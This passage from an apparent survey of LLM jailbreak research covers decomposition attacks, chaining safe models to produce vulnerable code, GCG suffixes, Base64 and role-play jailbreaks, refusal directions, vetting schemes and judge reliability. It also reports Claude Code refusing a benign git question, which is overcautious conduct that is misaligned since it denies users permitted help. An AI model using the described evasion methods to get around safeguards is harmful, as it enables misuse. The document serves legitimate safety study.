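Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured the gain by having a small language model do the dividing and combining. The small model is given a forbidden question and writes several innocent-looking ones that would help to answer it. A larger model, with filters on its inputs and outputs, answers those. The small model then extracts the useful facts and tries the original question again. The questions came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for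 dangerous knowledge, and the researchers used only those that the filter flagged when asked directly. If p₀ is the probability that the small model gave to the right answer beforehand and p₁ is the probability afterwards, the leak is

p₁ log(p₁/p₀).

Multiplying by p₁ keeps the score low when the probabilities are small. With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores 0.02. The table compares the average leak from this method with the leak from PAIR, the jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the request.

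| Small model | Subject | Divided questions | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Dividing the question leaked more information in every row, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off the filters less often. Choosing the right option in a test is a long way from making anything dangerous, and the small models started with less knowledge than a trained attacker would have.

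The Berkeley game gives this attack a cost of zero. Each smaller question is harmless and the model is right to answer it, so C is zero for every input in the sum. The closest match among the old categories is a privacy violation, which also needs no misclassification. Glukhov and colleagues make a similar comparison, to data holders who deleted names from records to protect the people in them. Researchers still identified individuals by combining the details that remained.

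### Sharing the work between models

An attacker can also divide a task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this on 300 programming tasks, each calling for a working program with a particular security hole. They asked a leading model for a secure program, which it wrote without refusing, and then had a weaker open-weight model add the hole. With Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama alone succeeded about 2% of the time, or 3% when it did both steps, so the gain came from combining the models and not merely from dividing the task.

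The advantage was smaller when the weaker model was better at the task. Mistral 7B scored 24% alone and 50% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, Claude had written the tasks, and all these models are now obsolete. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improved. But an attacker doesn't need the stronger model if one that refuses nothing can do the whole task.

The benefit of dividing a request into smaller ones also depends on the subject. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that for cybersecurity questions the gain over asking directly was only modest, while for biology it was larger.

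Glukhov and colleagues worked out what a guarantee against divided questions would cost. Their defence withholds answers at random. If a single answer could leak at most L, and the provider will tolerate an average leak of ε per question, the model may answer with probability

t = min(ε/L, 1).

Suppose L is 0.5 and the provider will accept a total leak of 1 from a user who asks 20 questions. If the answers are independent in the sense the proof requires, ε can be 0.05, and t is 10%. An honest chemist would then get answers to one in ten of the questions the defence applied to. The calculation also assumes that the provider knows which 20 questions came from the same person.

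### Checking who is asking

If the provider can't tell from the text whether a user is malicious, it can replace f(x) with f(x, a), where a is what it knows about the account. This can reduce the unavoidable loss calculated above if malicious users are rarer among the accounts it approves.

OpenAI's scheme had three levels in May 2026. Standard users got the ordinary safeguards. Approved defenders got fewer refusals for work such as analysing malicious software, though OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group could use the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. When the next prompt asked for the React demonstration to run against a live website, the version for approved defenders refused and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI has since renamed the upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and even approved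 users have to turn on the reduced refusals.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also has three tiers as of October 2026. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, while Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government. Everyone can still use the company's general models to review their own code for weaknesses.

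A security tester can at least show that the system's owner agreed to the test. Nobody can give equivalent consent for a question about a virus, so a similar scheme for biology would have to rely more on who is asking and where they work.

The hackers would have found it harder to get their story accepted under either company's scheme, because they would have needed evidence of their employer as well as a sentence in a prompt. But a well-funded group might set up a real firm or steal an approved account. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through a vendor's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic require stronger login security for approved users because of the risk of account theft.

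Much of the burden falls on people who haven't applied. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new configuration options for git, a program that tracks changes to code, and getting a refusal on cybersecurity grounds with a link to the application form. Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. But the newsletter also suggests that approval depends on published work and a known employer. If so, a student or self-taught tester with the same honest purpose could be turned away. That impression comes from a few early cases, and Anthropic's current rules do let individuals apply.

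Some of Anthropic's criteria have little to do with an applicant's own intentions. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation works, including whether anyone could compel it to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital's security team could find it harder to get help because of the country it is in.

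### Watching the whole account

A provider can also judge an account by its whole history. In the base-rate example, suppose a second signal has the same error rates as the first and errs independently. About 90 malicious and 100 harmless requests would set off both signals, so nearly half the alarms would be correct instead of fewer than 1%.

Real signals are rarely independent. Someone who tests security for a living asks suspicious-looking questions every day, so a second alarm about that person adds little evidence. A filter that considers earlier messages can also carry a mistake forward. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported in April that once Claude had objected to something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and researchers had to start over. A filter that ignored earlier messages would have avoided this, but it would have been easier to evade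 by splitting a task across messages.

Monitoring accounts requires keeping records of what people ask. By default, Anthropic's programme requires data retention so that the company can look for misuse, and requires that people be able to review what the automated systems flag. OpenAI's approval doesn't include an exemption from storage either. This is awkward for the defenders the programmes are meant to help, because their conversations may describe weaknesses that a client hasn't yet fixed. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible ones keep the records on infrastructure they control.

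Account records helped expose the espionage campaign because the operators sent so many requests through Anthropic's service. An attacker who spreads a task over several accounts leaves less evidence in each, and if the accounts are with different companies, no company has the whole record. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the provider of the stronger model would have seen only a request for a secure program. The attacker can add the security hole with a downloaded model, which no provider monitors.

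## Whether jailbreaks are adversarial examples

A jailbreak requires the model to make a mistake, because it has to answer a request that it would normally refuse, whereas dividing a harmful task into innocent questions doesn't. Researchers had already spent a decade studying inputs that cause mistakes, mostly altered images, which they call adversarial examples. Many of them applied the idea to jailbreaks. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, class jailbreaks as adversarial attacks, which they describe as manipulated inputs that lead a model to produce "reliably erroneous outputs". The label matters because it creates expectations about how to test a model, which defences work and whether any defence can fully succeed.

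### Two definitions from 2013

Biggio and others at Cagliari, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, start with a malicious sample x₀, such as a PDF file that carries malware. The classifier gives each file a score g(x) and lets the file through if the score is below zero. The attacker looks for an altered file x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the attacker has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can change. The limit exists because the altered sample still has to do its job, so a malware author can't simply delete parts of the file. The Cagliari group also added a term that favours inputs resembling legitimate ones, because a classifier's score is unreliable for inputs unlike its training data.

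Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images. They start with an image x that a network f classifies correctly and choose a wrong label l. They then look for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l.

The Cagliari group fixed the size of the change and searched for the most confident mistake. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. Their altered photographs looked like the originals, but AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled every one in their published sample an ostrich. Random changes are much less effective. A classifier still recognised 51% of the handwritten digits that random noise had made hardly readable, but none of the digits that the search had altered far less.

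*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a small, crafted change to a natural input that makes the model give a wrong output.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak in similar terms. To get an answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse, the attacker submits a modified prompt P′. The table compares an altered image with two kinds of jailbreak.

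| Part of the definition | Altered image | Suffix found by a program | Role-play or persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model handles the original correctly | Yes | Yes, it refuses | Yes, it refuses |
| The change leaves the right answer the same | Yes | Yes | Usually, though a stated purpose may be true |
| The change is small | Yes | No, but the request stays intact | No |
| The output is wrong | Yes, the label is false | The model should have refused, but its answer may be accurate | The same |

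An adversarial example does not always require a small change to the input. An attacker who edits a PDF file only has to preserve what the file does, and someone who wants forbidden instructions only has to preserve the question. Jailbreaks are therefore closer to the Cagliari definition than to the one for images. The attacker's goal is a bigger problem for the comparison. Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks aim to "elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors". A jailbreak counts as an adversarial example only if failing to refuse is treated as the error, however good the answer is.

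### Suffixes found by search

The resemblance is closest when a program writes the jailbreak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested ARCA and GBDA, two existing programs that search for harmful text inputs. Each could choose 30 tokens and succeeded if the model then wrote a particular toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot with some safety training, neither succeeded more than 8% of the time.

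Carlini and colleagues used tests with known solutions to find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attack programs were weak. They tried up to a million token sequences on GPT-2 to find some that produced a rare output, then ran each attack program to see whether it could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests, and 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

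Carlini and colleagues also attacked three systems that add image input to Vicuna or the related model LLaMA, and their attacks through images succeeded every time. This showed that the underlying language models would produce harmful text if an attacker could adjust their input smoothly. It wasn't a controlled comparison with text attacks, because the systems differed from the text-only Vicuna and the attackers could change the image as much as they liked. They conjectured that a better search over text would also succeed.

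Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published such a search a month later. Their program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix. It looks for the suffix that minimises

L(x) = −log p(t | x),

where x is the whole prompt and t is an opening that agrees to the request. L is low when the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that begins that way usually continues. The gradient suggests which tokens to replace, and the program tries a batch of replacements and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues fitted one suffix to 25 requests on Vicuna, and it worked on 98% of new requests. A suffix fitted in the same way to Llama 2 worked on 84%.

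They also fitted suffixes to several versions of Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, and tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. The table shows how many of the 388 harmful requests each model tried to carry out.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With the best of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
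| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's main text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models. PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each request. Szegedy and colleagues had seen similar transfer between image classifiers, where images that fooled one of their networks caused error rates between 2% and 87% in others.

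The result for Claude 2 suggests that transfer isn't universal. Suffixes that work on Vicuna may work on GPT models because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers and so partly imitates those models. A content filter may also have protected Claude 2. Longer searches could reduce transfer because the suffix became too closely fitted to the models used in the search. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) also found that suffixes made for Vicuna lost much of their effect on other models.

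These success rates are out of date because the models are obsolete. Zou and colleagues also told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) later found, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, that a suffix acts mainly through the few formatting tokens just before the model's answer. Suffixes that dominate those tokens more strongly work on a wider range of requests. By interfering with this mechanism, the researchers at least halved the attack's success rate with little loss of ordinary performance. They also used the finding to make suffixes that worked on more requests, up to five times as many.

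### Attacks that work through meaning

A person writing a jailbreak by hand might ask the model to play a character with no rules, or claim to need the answer for research. Such prompts work because of their meaning. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails to stop them.

Wei and colleagues called the first failure mode "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a jailbreak can make the first two aims conflict with the third. One type tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and is then less likely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary writing. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

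The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. The main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 understood and answered harmful requests written in Base64. Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on the two causes on the leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing.

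Neither cause resembles what happens with altered images. A network's error on an adversarial image is surprising because the image is almost identical to one the network classifies correctly. A request in Base64 is probably unlike anything the model saw in safety training, so its failure to refuse is less surprising. An ordinary image classifier can't have competing objectives because it has only one task.

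But suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks overlap. Zou and colleagues' program searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, and the enthusiastic phrase exploits the same weakness. Some of the suffixes it found even contained readable fragments requesting such an opening. When the suffixes failed on a request to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the request by hand, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

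Wei and colleagues' explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says that why these failures happen is still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from tests that combined attacks that a model could resist individually. This result fits the hypothesis, but safety training that was weak for another reason might fail in the same way.

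A filter that flags improbable strings of tokens would catch many jailbreak suffixes but not a role-play prompt in ordinary prose. The Berkeley scheme puts both kinds of jailbreak in the same cell as "the shifty spammer", so a defender can't tell from the cell which filter to build.

### An internal direction for refusal

If a language model contains something like a classifier that decides whether to refuse, a jailbreak could be an adversarial example against that classifier. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found some evidence for this. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, a. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction. They then removed that direction by replacing a, throughout the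 model, with

a − (a · r) r,

where r is the direction scaled to length one. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but without this direction they refused far fewer. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests.

This intervention requires access to the model's internal activity, so it shows how someone can control refusal but not how a particular jailbreak prompt works. Later research found that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Typical pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means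 a right angle. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction can therefore control refusal even though refusal has several components.

Another finding counts against treating every jailbreak as a misclassification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's internal activity still marked the request as harmful. In those cases the model classified the request correctly and answered anyway, whereas AlexNet misclassified other things as ostriches. A defender could monitor that internal signal, and Anthropic's latest filter for weapons questions does something similar with its linear probe.

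### What carries over from images

Researchers who work on adversarial images judge a model by the worst input they can find. This standard also suits jailbreaks, because a high average refusal rate offers little protection if one prompt gets past the refusals every time. But gradient search, the usual way to find the worst image, remains less reliable for text. In 2026, Rando and colleagues still described automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random.

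Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, showed that much of the difficulty comes from the tokens. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. By adjusting the embeddings directly, Schwinn and colleagues made Llama 2 begin to comply with every harmful request in their test set, after about nine steps on average. Only someone running the model can do this, and the adjusted embeddings don't correspond to any words. The attack therefore shows how easily gradients can be used to find a harmful input when the input can be adjusted smoothly, but not that any text would have the same effect.

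Tests by attackers who know the defence have proved necessary for text, as they did for images. Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. A second model checked every possible piece of the prompt and blocked the prompt if any piece looked harmful. The proof assumed that an attacker's prompt would include the original harmful request. One of the pieces would then be that request, so the defence would catch it as reliably as the second model could recognise harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues avoided the guarantee by writing a vague, harmless request and using an optimised suffix to steer the answer towards harm. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on 12 defences in 2025 confirmed the need to test with attackers who know the defence.

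Adversarial training has carried over less well. The developer repeatedly searches for inputs on which the model fails and trains it to handle them correctly. For images, this means looking for weights θ that minimise

E[max L(f(x′; θ), y)],

where L is the error, y is the right answer, the maximum is over all permitted alterations x′ of an image, and E is an average over images. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version and reduced one network's error rate on handwritten digits from 1.6% to below 1.2%. But Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that the search had been too expensive for practical use. They added that no model had yet become resistant while keeping the best accuracy on ordinary images.

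With text, developers can't compute the maximum, so they train on attacks they already know. This may stop those attacks but not others. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues almost always succeeded against defences of this kind. Mismatched generalisation may explain this, since a model that learns to refuse a request in one disguise may not refuse it in another.

The expectation that attacks transfer between models has held better for strategies than for exact strings. In the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, some prompt injection strategies worked on models from several developers. The evidence that suffixes transfer is weaker, since much of the early success may have come from Vicuna's close relation to ChatGPT. A suffix found on an open-weight model could still work on a developer's own model, though the developer can't assume it will.

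Image research also left many researchers pessimistic about defences. Zou and colleagues wrote that developers almost never used the best defences, because they needed too much computation, reduced accuracy and stopped only narrow kinds of attack. They also wrote that detectors for adversarial images had universally failed. For language models, this pessimism is still justified about guarantees but less so about practical protection. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023 that filters might work better for text than they had for images. Anthropic's latest filter supports this, although experts found a universal jailbreak for an earlier version and Nasr and colleagues defeated several other filters. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case.

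### Are jailbreaks the easier problem?

Some researchers argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors. Rando and colleagues illustrate the argument with a classifier that should label guacamole, but never a cat, as "guacamole". That label is sometimes right, so a defender can't block it and has to work out whether the image shows guacamole. But instructions for building explosives are supposed to be unacceptable whatever the user wrote, so the defender only has to keep the model from producing them.

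In symbols, a robust image classifier must satisfy

f(x + r) = f(x) for every small r,

at each image x that it classifies correctly. A model that resists jailbreaks must satisfy

f(x) ∉ H for every x,

where H is the set of forbidden outputs. The second condition never mentions the right answer to x. Zou and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 when they observed that no change to a prompt should make harmful output acceptable.

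This may help explain why filters have worked better for text. A filter can't detect a classifier's mistake from the word "ostrich" alone, but it can recognise weapons instructions from the answer itself, often without information about how the user obtained them.

Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, so it's hard to define H or to check that the model never produces anything in it. A user can also ask for the knowledge in parts, none of which belongs to H. Rando and colleagues are equally doubtful about methods that look for an internal direction and use it to block unwanted behaviour. Researchers once used similar methods to detect adversarial images, but newer attacks evaded them. Other researchers have already shown that some of the methods for language models don't reliably prevent harmful answers.

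The reply is convincing against a promise that a model will never give harmful help. It is less convincing against a narrower claim about particular outputs that almost no user needs, such as detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. Even for those outputs, the second condition is harder for the defender to meet in one respect, because it has to hold for every possible prompt, while the condition for images covers only small changes to images that the classifier already gets right. The first step of the argument also fails for much of what models refuse, including the demonstration of the React flaw, because the same output is acceptable for some users.

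## Judging attacks without correct labels or limits on the input

Studies of altered images had a correct label for every test image and a limit on how much an attacker could change it. Studies of jailbreaks usually lack both. Researchers used the labels to count successful attacks and the limit to compare defences. Barreno and colleagues had also assumed in 2010 that a defender could obtain true labels, because they needed labels to calculate cost in their games.

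### What the pixel limit did

A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A standard test lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, or 8/255 of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change r that will

maximise L(f(x + r), y) subject to |rᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i,

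where L is the classifier's error and rᵢ is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers run the attack on every image in a test set and report how many the classifier still gets right. If the images, the limit and the attack are the same, a defence that keeps 50% of the labels correct has done better than one that keeps 45%.

The limit also saved researchers from having to label the altered images. If someone has labelled the original photograph as a cat, the altered photograph should have the same label, because such a small change can't turn the cat into a dog. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this "label propagation".

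Researchers could also check their tests by removing the limit. An attacker with no limit can replace the cat with a dog, so every defence should fail. If one doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even when they can use any prompt.

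Even with correct labels and a limit on the input, researchers often overestimated their defences. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed that 18 defences were weaker than their developers had reported. Finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard in general, so testers know only the worst change their search found.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service that an attacker could threaten only with changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Researchers often mentioned a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily to evade a copyright detector, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an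 image makes the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

These attackers differ in what they have to preserve. The streamer has to keep the content of a particular video, while the spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can choose any form for it. Other attackers only have to avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything. A jailbreaker is usually most like the spammer.

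Gilmer and colleagues showed how little the limit guaranteed by attacking what was then the best defence for handwritten digits. It had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the background without limit but left each digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image caused an error after a median of six tries.

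Goodfellow, a co-author of this critique, had helped to establish the limit. He and his colleagues had intended the limited setting as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions didn't seem to carry over.

### Why the limit lapses for jailbreaks

Rando and colleagues accept that the pixel limit was artificial, but they think the field lost something when it moved on. They argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones, which researchers had not solved either.

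The limit existed because the correct label depends on the image. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog and gets the label "dog" has not found an error, and the limit excludes such replacements. When a model must never produce certain outputs, any prompt that produces one counts as a successful attack, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

This removes the need for a limit on the input but doesn't settle what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user already had it. So even when an output is banned, whether it shows an attack depends partly on the input. The input isn't always enough to decide, because some requests are acceptable from one user and not from another.

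The problem is harder to solve because it is hard to define. Some defences for images came with a mathematical guarantee that covered every change within the limit. Developers of language models usually have neither a set of permitted inputs nor a formal definition of harm, so they have no basis for such a guarantee.

Evaluation becomes harder because someone has to judge the model's usefulness as well as its safety. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A comparable defence for an image classifier would lower its accuracy on ordinary images, which is easy to measure, but no single test covers everything people do with a language model. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

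The problem also affects membership inference, a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. The question used to have a definite answer because researchers knew what was in the training set. But a language model may have learned the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and Wikipedia without training on the book, and its training set may contain many partial copies of the same text. Even the developer might struggle to say which texts count as members.

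### Should researchers bring limits back?

Rando and colleagues discuss the optimistic view that the problems look harder because researchers have turned to real attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues wanted. They agree that the field could have set itself toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to adding a prefix of fixed length. They also consider the view that several layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough in practice. They accept that such systems protect users, but worry that they are too complex and secretive for outsiders to test properly.

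They advise researchers who want to understand why attacks work to choose a bounded problem with a formal definition. They also see value in attacking a poorly defined target when the aim is to expose a real danger and the potential harm is clear. One reason to study bounded problems is that a model that resists every prompt must also resist every prompt in which the attacker has added at most 20 tokens to a fixed question. A model that fails this easier test can't be secure against an unrestricted attacker. Passing a bounded test, as the defence for handwritten digits did, shows much less.

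Schwinn and colleagues made similar proposals in 2025. One is to test whether an attack can get a model to use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harmful advice. Another is to train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Since a working input is known to exist, failure to find one is due to the attack's weakness rather than the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues had used the same reasoning when they tested attack programs on GPT-2.

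Schwinn and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their own proposals. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get most leading models to answer it. Automated attacks had not found this weakness, and a researcher who studied only 20-token additions would have missed it too. Models also change so quickly that a solution to a small problem may soon be obsolete. Bounded tests are therefore better for comparing attack programs or defences than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

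### Who decides whether an attack worked

Early studies of jailbreaks often counted any answer without a refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a success. A program can check for these phrases, but an answer without one can still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The published example, which was cut short, looked like the start of instructions for a bomb. The full answers in their own tests were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing anyone could act on.

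Souly and colleagues built a judge, StrongREJECT, that tries to measure how useful an answer is. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.5 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.625, while a refusal always scores 0.

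They then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared the median ratings with the scores of nine automated judges. The table shows five of the judges. HarmBench is a classifier that another team trained to recognise harmful behaviour. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the people's ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

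| Judge | Average score minus human rating | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Text matching overstated success by almost half the scale and ranked the jailbreaks partly in reverse. This is probably because the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to make the model's answers worse, as Souly and colleagues found. Nikolić and colleagues later called this effect the jailbreak tax. A researcher who used text matching to choose the most dangerous jailbreak could easily have picked one that produced nonsense.

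StrongREJECT's weakness is that a convincing answer can be incorrect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) in which models fooled the judges with deceptive answers that sounded harmful.

### Two audits with different results

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two collections of answers that people had labelled. The best judge, JADES, divides a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes in one collection and 3.9% in the other.

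Another judge, JailbreakBench, classified 85.5% of the answers in the second collection correctly, but about a third of the attacks it reported as successes had failed. Its accuracy could still be high because only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time.

Mu worked alone. Each collection came from a team that had built one of the six judges, which could have favoured JADES in one collection, but JADES also did best in the other.

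*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, found that four judges, including HarmBench, were right only slightly more often than chance. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, collected human labels for 6,642 of the answers, and tested the judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

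Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the answers. To save money, they asked people to label only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the sample consisted largely of answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The result therefore doesn't show that judges do no better than chance on everything a model writes.

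The sample does show how often that version of StrongREJECT was wrong when it reported a success. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside this number and 22% beside the number of harmless answers, but the counts show that the percentages are swapped.) An unusually strict definition of harm can't explain the low figure, because people could label even unworkable instructions harmful, as long as the model was trying to comply.

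Human labels can't be treated as the correct labels either, because people disagree. In one of Mu's collections, three people labelled each answer, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good, but some disagreement remains. People can also apply different standards. Instructions that wouldn't work might count as a successful attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which measured compliance, but not for someone who measures usefulness.

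Rando and colleagues add that people without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to check, but a model's help would make little difference to a criminal.

### How a 5% success rate becomes 14%

Judges' errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacks (5%) succeed. A judge that catches 90% of successes finds 45 of them. If it also wrongly counts 10% of the 950 failures as successes, it adds 95 more. The total is then 140 reported successes (14%), about two-thirds of which are mistakes.

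In general, if s is the true success rate, t is the share of successes that the judge catches and e is the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the reported rate is

r = ts + e(1 − s).

A defence that halved the true rate to 2.5% would lower the reported rate only from 14% to 12%, so a real improvement could look trivial. A researcher who knows t and e can correct for them with

s = (r − e) / (t − e).

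With the figures above, this gives 0.04/0.80, or 5%. If e were 12% instead of 10%, the same reported rate of 14% would imply a true rate of only 2.6%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the judge's errors, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that these errors varied with both the attack and the model under attack.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Many studies count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of n answers. If none of the answers is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false success is

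1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

At the 3.9% error rate that JADES achieved in Mu's second collection, 20 answers would produce at least one false success 55% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, and many of the 20 answers would be plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the answers in that collection. But some attacks make far more than 20 attempts. Best-of-N, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested, randomly changes a request and can try up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

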